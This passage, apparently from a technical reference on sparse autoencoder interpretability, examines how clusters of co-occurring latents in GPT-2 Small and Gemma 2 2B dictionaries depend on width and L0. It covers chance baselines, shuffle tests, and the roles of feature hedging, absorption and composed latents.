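This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 and Gemma results, because $k$ grows along with the width. From the first size to the second, $k$ and the width both double, and the median family size stays the same. From the second to the third, $k$ doubles while the width grows by only 50%, and the families get larger. This is consistent with more active latents enlarging clusters and more width shrinking them, but three sizes aren't enough to establish that when both settings change.

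*Feature Hedging* (2025), a later study of Gemma 2 2B, measured hedging, an effect related to co-occurrence, over a much larger range of widths. It covers widths from 128 to 65,536 at layer 12, the layer that Clarke and colleagues used. Hedging happens when a dictionary is too narrow to give every concept a latent, and a latent for one concept absorbs part of a correlated concept's direction. The researchers added 64 new latents to a trained dictionary, then trained both this dictionary and an unmodified copy on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should change more along the new latents' directions than along random ones.

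Hedging was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but it never reached zero, even at 65,536 latents. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 made little difference by comparison. The measure tracks the directions of latents, not which latents fire together, so it can't confirm the cluster trends. It is still a reason for caution about the narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries, where a co-occurring pair may be two mixtures of concepts rather than two concepts.

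None of the cluster measurements holds L0 fixed as width changes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does, keeping $k$ at 128 for widths from 512 to 131,072, but it compares how often single latents fire, not how often they fire together. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries could be used to run the same test on clusters, because at some layers they come in four widths with the same target L0.

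## What happens to clusters when more latents may fire per token?

At a fixed width, clusters get larger as more latents fire per token. Clarke and colleagues found this by comparing Gemma Scope dictionaries from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with different L0s. At layer 12, with 16,384 latents, the share of latents active per token ranges from 0.13% (L0 of 22) to 2.7% (L0 of 445). As with width, they report the mean cluster sizes only in a plot.

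This comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing widths. The limit of 200 latents on the largest group is always 1.2% of the dictionary, and the amount of training data stays the same. The cut-off can still vary, because if a dictionary with a high L0 has more strong links, the search needs a higher cut-off to stay within the limit. That should make its clusters smaller, but the clusters at high L0 were larger. Some of that growth is due to chance, since a latent fires alongside more others when more latents are active at once.

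Clarke and colleagues found that L0 counted over groups stays close to the ordinary L0 across these dictionaries, so most of the latents active on a token come from different groups even when L0 is high. Clusters could still be larger, because a rarely active cluster hardly affects the average. Suppose a cluster is active on 1 token in 500, and an average of 2.5 of its latents fire on those tokens. Counting it as one unit lowers L0 by 1.5/500, or 0.003. About 330 such clusters would lower L0 by 1, and a drop from 80 to 79 would be almost invisible on a plot.

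How the clustered fraction changes with L0 is unclear. Clarke and colleagues plot this fraction but describe in words only how it changes with width. The mean group size doesn't show the trend either, because it can rise while the clustered fraction falls. For example, if the average cluster grows from three latents to four while the clustered fraction drops from 12% to 11%, the mean group size (counting isolated latents as groups of one) rises from 1.087 to 1.090.

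### The " of" cluster at two values of L0

One cluster shows how a dictionary can represent the same phrases differently when L0 changes. It is from the default dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 80.47. The cluster's latents fire on the token " of" in phrases that describe an amount, such as "one of the patron saints". The hub latent (12257) fires in every case, while the spoke latents fire only for certain kinds of amount, including "some of" (15441) and "all of" (12649).

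Phrases between "some of" and "all of" activate the hub and both of these spokes, and the relative strength of the two spokes indicates the amount. The phrase is more like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and more like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. The cluster can therefore represent "many of" without a separate latent.

Clarke and colleagues sorted the phrases into six groups by their wording and found that the groups form a continuum when plotted by latent activations. The hardest groups to tell apart were plain "one of" and "one of" with a stated total, as in "one of the three". They suspect that this is partly because of how they labeled the phrases, since the total can appear far from the word "of". A similar cluster exists at layer 18.

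The layer 12 dictionary with an L0 of 22 has a similar cluster of five latents, which divide the phrases into much more distinct categories. Clarke and colleagues take this to suggest that the sparser dictionary relies less on combinations of latents. They found the first cluster while looking through clusters of five to seven latents, so the two are probably close in size.

Based on this case, the post hypothesizes that when fewer latents may fire per token, dictionaries will express fewer concepts by mixing latents, and clusters like the " of" cluster will become rarer. The post describes this condition as "higher L0 sparsity", which here means a lower L0, although elsewhere in the post "L0 sparsity" means the L0 value itself.

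A single pair of clusters is weak support for this, because two dictionaries can differ even when their L0 is the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained dictionaries several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the latents from two runs and measured how similar the paired directions were, where 1 means identical. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, the similarity for TopK dictionaries was only about 0.80, and it was lower for latents that fired rarely than for those that fired often. Some of the difference between the two " of" clusters could come from the training run instead of L0. Training each dictionary again from a few different starting weights would show how much.

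### What goes wrong when L0 doesn't match the number of concepts

A low L0 can make categories more distinct, but it can also damage the dictionary. Nobody knows how many concepts are present on a token in a language model, so researchers test this on synthetic data, where they choose the concepts and can check whether the dictionary finds them.

Song and colleagues built 50,000 vectors from 40 concepts, each with its own direction. Every vector contained exactly 8 concepts, picked at random and given random strengths. They trained TopK dictionaries with 40 latents, enough for one per concept, and varied the number allowed to fire from 2 to 16. They scored each dictionary by matching each latent to a different concept and averaging the similarity of their directions.

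Recovery was best when exactly 8 latents could fire. It fell sharply below 8, which Song and colleagues attribute to having too few active latents for all the concepts present, so the dictionary has to merge several concepts into one latent or leave some out. Recovery fell gradually above 8. The dictionary can still represent every concept, but it may learn several latents with nearly the same direction, and which latents it learns depends more on the starting weights.

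The experiment is crude, though, because the vectors have only eight numbers each. Almost any eight directions can rebuild such a vector exactly if their strengths can be positive or negative, so once 8 latents may fire, a dictionary can in principle reconstruct the data perfectly without having found the true concepts. A random direction in such a small space also has a fairly close match among 40 others, so even a bad dictionary scores well above zero.

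Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used roomier spaces and explain in more detail why a low L0 causes merging. Their simplest example has two concepts, A and B, with equal strength. A appears alone on 40% of tokens, A and B appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The dictionary has two latents. The last column below adds what the clustering procedure would measure in each case:

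| Dictionary | Error on A alone | Error on A and B | Mean error | Jaccard similarity of the two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent each for A and B, both may fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One latent each for A and B, only one may fire | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| First latent mixes A and B, only one may fire | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |

If only one latent may fire, a correct dictionary misses concept B completely whenever A and B are both present. A latent that points between A and B is slightly wrong on every token where it fires, but its average error is less than half as large. Training minimizes average error, so it produces the mixed latent.

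The strong link between the two latents also disappears, although A and B appear together as often as before. In the mixed dictionary, the second latent never fires. The clustering procedure would report two isolated latents where it previously found a cluster, which looks like the independence that interpreters hope for.

In a larger test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 correlated concepts, with 11 present on average, and trained dictionaries at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the dictionary learned the true concepts. At 18, some latents mixed concepts, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was affected, and those for common concepts were damaged the most. The dictionary trained at 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary with the true concepts at the same L0. Researchers who pick the dictionary with the lowest error at a given L0 would pick the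 wrong one.

Setting L0 slightly below the average number of concepts present was enough to make latents mix concepts. In an experiment with five concepts, two of them present on average, a dictionary started at the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8. One concept was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of it. When the correlation was negative, so was the component. In a language model, this might mean that a latent for French poetry includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together.

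They also prove that a correct dictionary is not a stable solution whenever some inputs contain more concepts than the number of latents allowed to fire. The proof is for a simplified SAE with no bias terms, and it predicts that any two concepts will mix if they are ever present together when only one can be represented. The trained dictionaries mixed only correlated concepts, so the proof doesn't fully describe what happens in practice.

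The damage from training with too low an L0 is hard to undo. When L0 rose gradually from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end, whereas starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 let the dictionary learn the true concepts.

### Is the L0 of the Gemma dictionaries too low?

To apply this to language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a way to estimate the right L0 without knowing the concepts. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the directions of every pair of latents. If many latents have absorbed part of the same concept, their directions move closer together and the average rises. In the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

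At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is about 200 to 250. The average similarity between the latents' directions rises steeply at low L0, and the latents work best for sparse probing just before that rise, at an L0 of around 200. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a known property of the text from only a few latents, 16 in this case, and the benchmark has over 100 such tasks. The probing results support the estimate independently, because the tasks don't depend on the directions being far apart.

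Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that the curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the estimate is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. They also found signs that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU dictionaries, the kind in Gemma Scope, performed better at a high L0 than dictionaries with one threshold for all latents, possibly because each latent's threshold can adjust separately.

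The best L0 also depends on width, because a narrower dictionary covers fewer concepts and so fewer of its latents should fire. In the 50-concept data, a dictionary with 25 latents did best near an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11. Gemma Scope's 16,384-latent dictionaries are half as wide as the 32,768-latent ones in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main language model experiments. If the right L0 fell in the same proportion, it would be around 140 to 170 for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, but a real model may not behave like the synthetic data.

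Even on that lower estimate, both " of" clusters come from dictionaries with too few active latents. An L0 of 80 is about half what the dictionary would need, and an L0 of 22 is less than a sixth. Most public dictionaries have the same problem, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 values below 100 are very common among them.

At least two things could therefore explain why the " of" categories are more distinct at an L0 of 22. The sparser dictionary may have learned cleaner latents, with one for each kind of amount. Or it may have too few active latents per token to use three for "many of", so it represents such phrases with the closest category and the finer distinction becomes part of the reconstruction error. A plot of the latents' activations would show well-separated groups in both cases.

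The same ambiguity applies to the general trend. Smaller clusters at a low L0 could mean that latents have become more independent, or that training has merged or dropped concepts whose latents used to fire together. The 445 dictionary is well above the estimated right value. If it contains near-duplicate latents, they would tend to fire on the same tokens and form clusters that each represent only one concept.

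Two checks would help separate these explanations for the " of" cluster. One is to compare the directions of the five latents at an L0 of 22 with the direction of the hub at 80. If training has merged the hub into the others, each of the five should contain part of the hub's direction. The other is to train a classifier on the cluster's activations alone to distinguish "some of", "many of" and "almost all of". If it does much worse at an L0 of 22 than at 80, the categories look cleaner because the dictionary has lost the cases in between.

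## How much of the trend is arithmetic?

Arithmetic probably explains a large part of the trend. Even if latents fired at random, pairs would co-occur less often in wider dictionaries, and the clustering procedure would find smaller clusters there. Clarke and colleagues compare observed co-occurrence with the rate expected by chance, but they don't report running the clustering on independent latents. This reference's own calculations, below, estimate what that would produce with the widths and sample size of the GPT-2 Small comparison. They use simplified dictionaries, so they give only the direction and rough size of each effect.

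### The average pair has to co-occur less

If $K$ latents are active on a token, $K(K-1)/2$ pairs co-occur there. The dictionary has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs in total, so the mean co-occurrence rate per pair is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[K(K-1)]}{N(N-1)}$$

If L0 stays the same, the mean co-occurrence rate over all pairs of latents falls roughly as $1/N^2$ as the dictionary width $N$ grows, whatever the latents mean. The number of pairs that fire together depends only on how many latents fire, so it hardly changes, while the number of possible pairs quadruples each time the width doubles.

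The number of other latents that fire alongside an active latent behaves differently. Averaged over all activations, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K(K-1)]}{\mathbb{E}[K]} = L_0 - 1 + \frac{\text{Var}(K)}{L_0}$$

and $N$ has dropped out. If exactly 30 latents fire on every token, an active latent has 29 partners, whether the dictionary has 768 latents or 49,152. A wider dictionary only spreads those partners over more candidates.

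To put numbers on this, suppose that latents fire independently and equally often, with an L0 of 30. Each latent then fires on a share $30/N$ of the 2.048 million tokens:

| Width | Tokens per latent | Expected co-occurrences per pair | Expected Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 80,000 | 3,125 | 0.020 |
| 1,536 | 40,000 | 781 | 0.0099 |
| 3,072 | 20,000 | 195 | 0.0049 |
| 6,144 | 10,000 | 49 | 0.0024 |
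| 12,288 | 5,000 | 12 | 0.0012 |
| 24,576 | 2,500 | 3.1 | 0.0006 |
| 49,152 | 1,250 | 0.76 | 0.0003 |

The expected count falls 4,096-fold from the narrowest dictionary to the widest, but the Jaccard similarity falls only about 65-fold because the number of tokens on which at least one of the two latents fires also shrinks.

The last column uses the formula for the Jaccard similarity expected by chance. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves it for species that live in the same habitats. The proof uses only the places where at least one of the two species is present. If the species are independent, each of those places has the same chance of containing both, so the expected share that contain both doesn't depend on how many such places there are.

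Random firing would therefore produce the steady fall in co-occurrence rates that Clarke and colleagues report. Departures from $1/N^2$ are also weak evidence of non-random co-occurrence, because they mostly reflect changes in L0. In Bussmann and Leask's GPT-2 dictionaries, for example, L0 rises from 35.2 at 768 latents to 42.4 at 49,152, which would by itself reduce the expected fall in the average rate from 4,096-fold to about 2,800-fold.

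The same formula applies when width is fixed and L0 changes. As L0 rises from 22 to 445, the range for Gemma's 16,384-latent dictionaries at layer 12, the mean co-occurrence rate of independent latents rises about 400-fold and their expected Jaccard similarity rises from 0.0007 to 0.014. A chance baseline is therefore as necessary for interpreting larger clusters at higher L0 as it is for smaller clusters at greater width.

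### Why averages can't detect clusters

The ratio of the average observed co-occurrence rate to the average expected rate is not enough to measure clustering, because it depends almost entirely on how much the number of active latents, $K$, varies from token to token. With an L0 of 30, the expected rate is proportional to about $L_0^2 = 900$, and the observed rate is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[K(K-1)]$. If exactly 30 latents fire on every token, the observed figure is 870, so the average pair co-occurs 3% less than chance predicts, even if the dictionary is full of clusters. If half the tokens have 20 active latents and half have 40, the figure is 970, or 8% more than chance, even if no two latents are specifically related.

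Clusters come from a small number of strongly linked pairs, which an average hides. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) measured the phi coefficient between pairs of latents in a dictionary of 20,480 latents for GPT-2 Large, with an average of 64 active per token. Phi is a correlation between the firing of two latents, and it is zero when they are independent. About 76% of the 209 million pairs had a slightly negative phi, which Levinson attributes to sparsity itself, because a sparse code can't make most pairs fire together. The mean was still slightly positive because a minority of pairs had values up to about 0.13.

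Phi also depends on dictionary width by construction, which matters when comparing dictionaries. Two latents that never co-occur have a phi of about $-L_0/N$ if they fire at the average rate. With an L0 of 30, that is about −0.04 at 768 latents and −0.0006 at 49,152, so latents that never co-occur would look almost independent in the wider dictionary.

### The limit on group size can create the trend

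The limit of 200 latents on the largest group is much tighter, relative to width, for a wide dictionary than for a narrow one. How this affects the results depends on how unequal the latents' firing rates are. Two extreme cases, both with completely independent latents, illustrate this.

Suppose first that firing rates differ a lot and that the sample is large enough for every Jaccard similarity to match its expected value. The expected similarity rises with the firing rate of either latent. If two latents score above the cut-off, each would therefore score at least as high when paired with the most frequent latent. Every other latent that has a link is then linked to the most frequent one, so the linked latents form a single group. The search lowers the cut-off until this group contains the 200 most frequent latents, and the rest are isolated. Counting isolated latents as groups of one,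 the mean group size is $N/(N-199)$.

At the other extreme, all latents fire equally often and only chance makes one pair overlap more than another, so the links form something close to a random graph. In a large random graph, a very large connected group emerges once each point has about one link on average. In the dictionary with 768 latents, a group of 200 is already a large share of the latents, so the search can lower the cut-off slightly past that point, to about 1.15 links per latent. With 49,152 latents, it has to stop earlier, at about 0.88. The share of latents with no links is $e^{-c}$ for an average of $c$ links, which gives the clustered fractions below.

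| Independent latents | 768 latents | 49,152 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unequal firing rates: clustered fraction | 26% | 0.4% |
| Very unequal firing rates: mean group size, with isolated latents | 1.35 | 1.004 |
| Equal firing rates: clustered fraction | about 68% | just under 60% |
| Equal firing rates: mean cluster size, without isolated latents | about 6 | about 4 |

The equal-rate figures are approximations from the theory of large random graphs, and a simulation would give slightly different values. In both cases, the clustered fraction falls with width even though the latents are unrelated. In the equal-rate case, which has many clusters, the clusters also shrink.

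Real dictionaries are somewhere in between. Most latents are sparse, but Sun and colleagues found latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the part of the activations that these dense latents represent and trained new dictionaries on the rest, far fewer dense latents appeared. This suggests that dense latents come from the language model's activations, so a wider dictionary won't necessarily get rid of them. Two independent latents that each fire on 30% of tokens have an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.18 at any width, which is about 9 times that of an average pair in the 768-latent dictionary and almost 600 times that of an average pair in the widest.

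The procedure can produce both the smaller clusters and the falling clustered fraction from independent latents. The plateau in the clustered fraction isn't safe evidence either, because a dictionary with one group of dense latents and many accidental pairs could show a steep fall at first, as the group becomes a smaller share of the whole, and then an almost flat line. The calculation doesn't show that the published clusters are accidental, though. Real links, such as those among the latents for uses of "how", score far above chance, which raises the cut-off that the search chooses and leaves less room for accidental pairs.

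### Rare latents, the threshold and the sample

Very rare latents can get high Jaccard similarities by chance. Suppose 5,000 latents in a wide dictionary each fire on just two tokens in the sample. They form about 12.5 million pairs, of which about 24 should share a token by chance. Each of those 24 pairs has a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, higher than most pairs of dense latents would get.

Latents that don't fire in the sample have the opposite effect, because the procedure counts them as isolated. In the training log published by jbloom, the window for detecting dead latents is 5,000 steps, or 20.48 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step. That is ten times the sample that Clarke and colleagues use. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would count as alive during training but would have about an 80% chance of not firing in the sample.

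Narrow dictionaries probably have few dead latents. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 31 have 6 dead latents on average. If half the latents in a dictionary of 49,152 never fired, a clustered fraction of 10% would be 20% of the working latents, and the expected count for a pair of working latents would be 3.1 instead of 0.76. The 3,072-latent dictionaries also have 161 duplicated latents, about 5% of the total. Duplicates that fire on the same tokens would form clusters that contain one concept twice.

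The fixed activation threshold of 1.5 in GPT-2 Small adds a smaller bias. The average strength per active latent is about 4.5 at a width of 768 and 3.4 at 49,152, calculated by dividing the total strength per token in jbloom's log by the L0 values above. Assuming for illustration that strengths follow an exponential distribution, the threshold would remove 28% of activations in the narrow dictionary and 36% in the wide one. Both latents in a pair have to pass the threshold, so co-occurrence would be about a fifth lower in the wide dictionary than if the threshold removed the same share of activations in both. This is small compared with a 4,096-fold fall, but it could push real links below the cut-off.

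The small sample size is a bigger problem. Levinson measured co-occurrence in the GPT-2 Large dictionary over 35 million tokens, which gives an average pair about 340 expected co-occurrences. The scan of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 covered only 5 million tokens, or about 12 expected co-occurrences per pair, and Levinson calls it underpowered. In the widest GPT-2 Small dictionary, an average pair has only 0.76. Levinson was looking for differences of a few percent between dictionaries, which takes much more data than finding strong links. If two latents in the widest GPT-2 Small dictionary each fire on 1,250 tokens and share 200 of them, the existing sample is enough to show that they are related. But it is too small to judge the weak and moderate pairs that make up nearly all of the distribution.

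### Which findings survive

The falling average co-occurrence rate contains almost no information about what the latents have learned. Comparing observed and expected rates is more informative, because the expected rate of an average pair also falls as $1/N^2$, so the effect of width cancels.

Clarke and colleagues found that some pairs of latents co-occur more often than expected. In the narrow dictionaries, chance can't explain a large excess, because an expected count of 3,125 varies randomly by only about 55 tokens either way. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as expected must therefore be related in some way. Tokens with unusually many active latents also raise the count, but they add a little to most pairs instead of a lot to a few.

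Chance matters much more in the widest dictionary. About 18% of independent pairs with an expected count of 0.76 would share at least two tokens, more than 2.6 times the expected count. About 18,600 of the 1.2 billion pairs would share seven or more. An excess in this dictionary is convincing only if the count is large or if the excess recurs for the same pair in new text.

*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* shows how much a chance baseline can change the interpretation of links. Chance could account for about 96% of the links that appeared in at least one sample, but only 3.5% of those that appeared in at least two and 0.4% of those that appeared in at least three. These shares are estimates because the experiment used a single shuffle per sample.

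Chance affects the reported decline in above-chance pairs in two opposite ways. If latents fire at about the average rate, small counts make more pairs look strongly related in a wide dictionary, so a decline despite this is more convincing. But many latents in a wide dictionary are much rarer than average. A pair with an expected count of 0.05 has only about a 5% chance of co-occurring at all, and so of exceeding its expected count. In the narrow dictionary, about half of all independent pairs exceed theirs, mostly by a few percent. The share of pairs above expectation could therefore fall with width even if latents relate to each other in the same way. The finding that above-chance pairs exist is solid, but the size of their decline is unknown until someone repeats the comparison with shuffled data.

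### A fairer comparison

The dictionaries should have the same L0, measured after any activation threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) includes two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that come close. One has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 43.4, and the other has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 41.5. If latents were independent, the mean co-occurrence rate in the wider dictionary should be about 23% of the rate in the narrower one. For GPT-2, a separate threshold for each latent would be fairer than a single threshold of 1.5. Levinson sets each threshold so that the latent fires about as often as it did under the training rule, which gives BatchTopK dictionaries (where the number of active latents is fixed across a batch of tokens) a consistent definition of "active".

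Each width also needs its own shuffled baseline. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying networks of neurons, describes a method that would carry over to SAE latents. The method shifts each neuron's activity by a different random amount along the recording, which keeps the neuron's firing rate and runs of activity but destroys precise co-activation with other neurons. It then reruns the complete analysis on the shuffled data. For latents, the rerun would have to include the search for a cut-off, since that search can itself create a trend. Applying the real data's cut-off to the shuffled data would instead show how many of the published links could be accidental.

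The baseline depends on the size of the shifts. GPT-2's dictionaries were trained on texts of 128 tokens, and some dense latents track a token's position. If each latent's activations shift by a whole number of texts, two latents that both fire early in a text will still overlap in the shuffled data, so the baseline will include the overlap that comes from position. Arbitrary shifts would remove that overlap from the baseline, and the same two latents would look related. Neither kind of shift preserves the number of active latents on each token, so a baseline that also accounts for tokens with unusually many active latents would have to swap activations between tokens while preserving those numbers. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) note in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* that ecologists have long disagreed about which properties a shuffle should preserve.

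Fifty shuffles should be enough to compare a whole-dictionary measure such as the clustered fraction, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/51, or about 0.02. That is far too coarse for testing pairs one by one, because a 5% test on 1.2 billion pairs of independent latents would flag about 60 million by chance.

The limit on group size should be proportional to the width. If it were 26% of the dictionary everywhere, the clustered fraction would be 26% at every width for independent latents with unequal firing rates, and would stay at about 68% for those with equal rates. Any remaining trend would then have to come from something else. But at a width of 49,152, a 26% limit would allow groups of 12,800 latents, which are too large to interpret. A smaller share would be more practical, but the match between widths would be rougher. It seems best to use a proportional limit for counting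 clusters and keep the limit of 200 for reading them.

Keeping a fixed percentage of pairs overcorrects, because the number of links per latent then grows with dictionary width. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) links the 1% of latent pairs whose firing patterns are most informative about each other, then runs a community-detection algorithm on the graph. That is reasonable for a single dictionary, but 1% of pairs is about 8 links per latent in a dictionary of 768 latents and about 490 in one of 49,152.

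Wider dictionaries also need more text. Keeping the expected count at 3,125 per pair would take 8.4 billion tokens at a width of 49,152, but a count that high is unnecessary. An expected count of 10 would take about 27 million tokens, less than a tenth of the text used to train the dictionaries. The narrowest dictionary reaches that count with about 6,600 tokens, so a comparison could equalize the noise across widths by using less text for narrower dictionaries.

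Finally, the comparison should report observed-to-expected ratios alongside Jaccard similarity, because the same similarity can reflect a weak association in one dictionary and a very strong one in another. If two latents fire at the average rate and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.05, they co-occur about 2.4 times as often as expected by chance at a width of 768 and about 156 times as often at 49,152. Splitting can also lower the similarity without weakening the association. Suppose two latents fire on 1,000 tokens each and share 500, giving a similarity of 0.33. If each divides evenly into two latents with 500 tokens, and the shared tokens spread evenly over the four new pairs, each pair has a similarity of 0.14 but the same observed-to-expected ratio as the original pair.

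Subtracting the expected Jaccard similarity, as Chung and colleagues propose, puts independent pairs at zero but doesn't solve this problem. The pair with a similarity of 0.05 would score 0.03 in the narrow dictionary and almost 0.05 in the wide one, which hardly reflects the difference between 2.4 and 156. Mainali and colleagues propose a different index,

$$\alpha = \log\left(\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}\right)$$

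where, for latents, $p_1$ would be the probability that one latent fires when the other does, and $p_2$ the probability that it fires when the other doesn't. The index is zero for independent latents at any firing rate, and the example pair would score about 1.0 at the narrow width and 5.2 at the wide one. The choice of index can even reverse a trend. Mainali and colleagues reanalyzed plant records from 16 Italian islands, where the original study had used Jaccard similarity and found that the plant communities of larger islands were less stable over time. With the new index, larger islands had the more stable communities, as ecological theory predicts. Islands with more species had inflated Jaccard scores, much as dictionaries with more frequent latents do.

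Ratios and $\alpha$ are unreliable when counts are tiny. A pair with an expected count of 0.001 that co-occurs once, for example, has a ratio of 1,000. Excluding pairs with an expected count below 5 would avoid this, but with 2.048 million tokens it would also exclude the average pair in the two widest GPT-2 dictionaries, so a larger sample is needed before applying the cutoff.

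## Why would a wider dictionary have fewer latents firing together?

Apart from the arithmetic, extra width could change what the latents represent, so that related latents stop firing together. One latent might come to represent a combination that used to activate two, or a specific latent might fire in place of a general one. Two latents in a narrow dictionary might also co-occur only because the dictionary has too few latents to represent a concept they share separately. Small models illustrate each mechanism, and in most of these models co-occurrence falls without the latents becoming independent.

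### Composed latents

Suppose every token describes a colored shape, with three colors and three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and one for each shape, so two fire on each token. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses a similar example to explain why a large dictionary might have composed latents, which stand for combinations of concepts.

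| | Six separate latents | Nine composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active per token | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength per token | 2 | 1.41 |
| Highest co-occurrence of any pair | 11% of tokens | 0% |
| Chance rate for a pair | 11% | 1.2% |

(The total strengths assume that each concept has strength 1 and that the concepts' directions are at right angles, so a composed latent points along the diagonal between two of them.)

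Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The nine latents incur a smaller penalty whether it counts active latents or sums their strengths, so training should converge to them once the dictionary is wide enough. Co-occurrence then disappears, but the latents don't become more independent. "Blue" and "square" fired together exactly as often as chance predicts, whereas "blue square" and "blue circle" never fire together.

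Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained SAEs on a smaller version with two sets of two concepts. The SAEs mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four concepts, and this largely persisted when 75% of the examples contained only one concept. But two sets of two are a special case because there are as many combinations as concepts. Two sets of 100 would have 10,000 combinations and only 200 concepts, and each combination would be rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the true concepts when the sets are large.

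Composition doesn't always make the code sparser either. Take two spaces of nine concepts each, with three concepts from each space present at a time. Separate latents need a dictionary of 18, with 6 active. Composed latents need a dictionary of 81, with 9 active, because three concepts from one space and three from the other make nine pairs. In general, if $a$ concepts are present from one space and $b$ from the other, separate latents cost $a + b$ and composed ones cost $ab$, so composition is cheaper only when one of the spaces has a single concept present. (Three composed latents that cover each concept once could also rebuild the activation. But the encoder scores every latent separately, and all nine pairs get the same score if the concepts are equally strong.)

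This counterexample depends on the penalty. If all six concepts have strength 1, the nine composed latents each fire at strength 0.47, for a total of 4.24, compared with 6 for the separate latents. The 81 composed latents are therefore better under an L1 penalty, like the one used for the GPT-2 Small dictionaries. They are worse under an L0 penalty, like the one used for Gemma Scope, because nine latents fire instead of six.

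*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a more general limit. If activations are sparse sums of a true set of concepts and every combination of concepts occurs, no dictionary that reconstructs all activations exactly can have a lower maximum number of active latents than the dictionary of the true concepts. For example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The limit doesn't apply to the colored shapes because a color never appears without a shape.

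The proof also assumes that each activation has only one sparse description. This excludes a dictionary with latents for "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", which a wide SAE has room for. In one toy experiment, an SAE had eight latents for four independent concepts, each present on 20% of examples. It learned a latent for each concept and one for the combination of the first two, which fired instead of their separate latents when both concepts were present. By chance, those two separate latents should have fired together on 4% of examples, but they never did. Of the other three latents, one was a duplicate and two died.

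*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes turning one GPT-2 Small layer 8 dictionary into the next larger one in steps, from 768 latents up to 12,288. Adding the latents that had no close match in the smaller dictionary raised L0. Replacing the smaller dictionary's latents with their counterparts from the larger one lowered L0 on average, so the larger dictionary represents similar information with fewer active latents. Some of the replacements resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as composed latents would. These opposite effects may partly explain why L0 levels off as the GPT-2 dictionaries get wider.

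### Absorption

Absorption removes the co-occurrence between the latent for a general concept and the latents for its special cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this using an SAE with four latents and four concepts with orthogonal directions. One concept was present in 25% of examples and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts were independent, the SAE learned one correct latent for each.

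Chanin and colleagues then made one of the 5% concepts a child of the 25% concept, so that it appeared only when its parent did, just as every dog is an animal. After training on this data, the parent's latent no longer fired when the child was present, and the child's latent added both directions to the reconstruction instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Write $p$ and $c$ for the directions of the parent and the child, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both concepts are present, the parent's latent fires at strength $1 - \delta$, and the child's latent adds $c + \delta p$:

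$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$, but the total strength is $2 - \delta$, so full absorption is the cheapest. With the probabilities from the experiment, the two extremes compare as follows:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent fires on | 25% | 20% |
| Child's latent fires on | 5% | 5% |
| Both fire on | 5% | 0% |
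| Both would fire by chance on | 1.25% | 1% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean total strength of the two latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The last row follows the published proof, in which the child latent's direction can be longer than 1. If its length stays at 1, the loss under full absorption is about 0.27, still below 0.30.

The child concept still never appears without the parent, so the concepts are as dependent as before, but the dependence between their latents changes sign. When the child's latent fires, the parent's latent now never fires, whereas before it always did. The clustering procedure would lose the link between two latents that had fired together four times as often as expected by chance, and it might report them as isolated.

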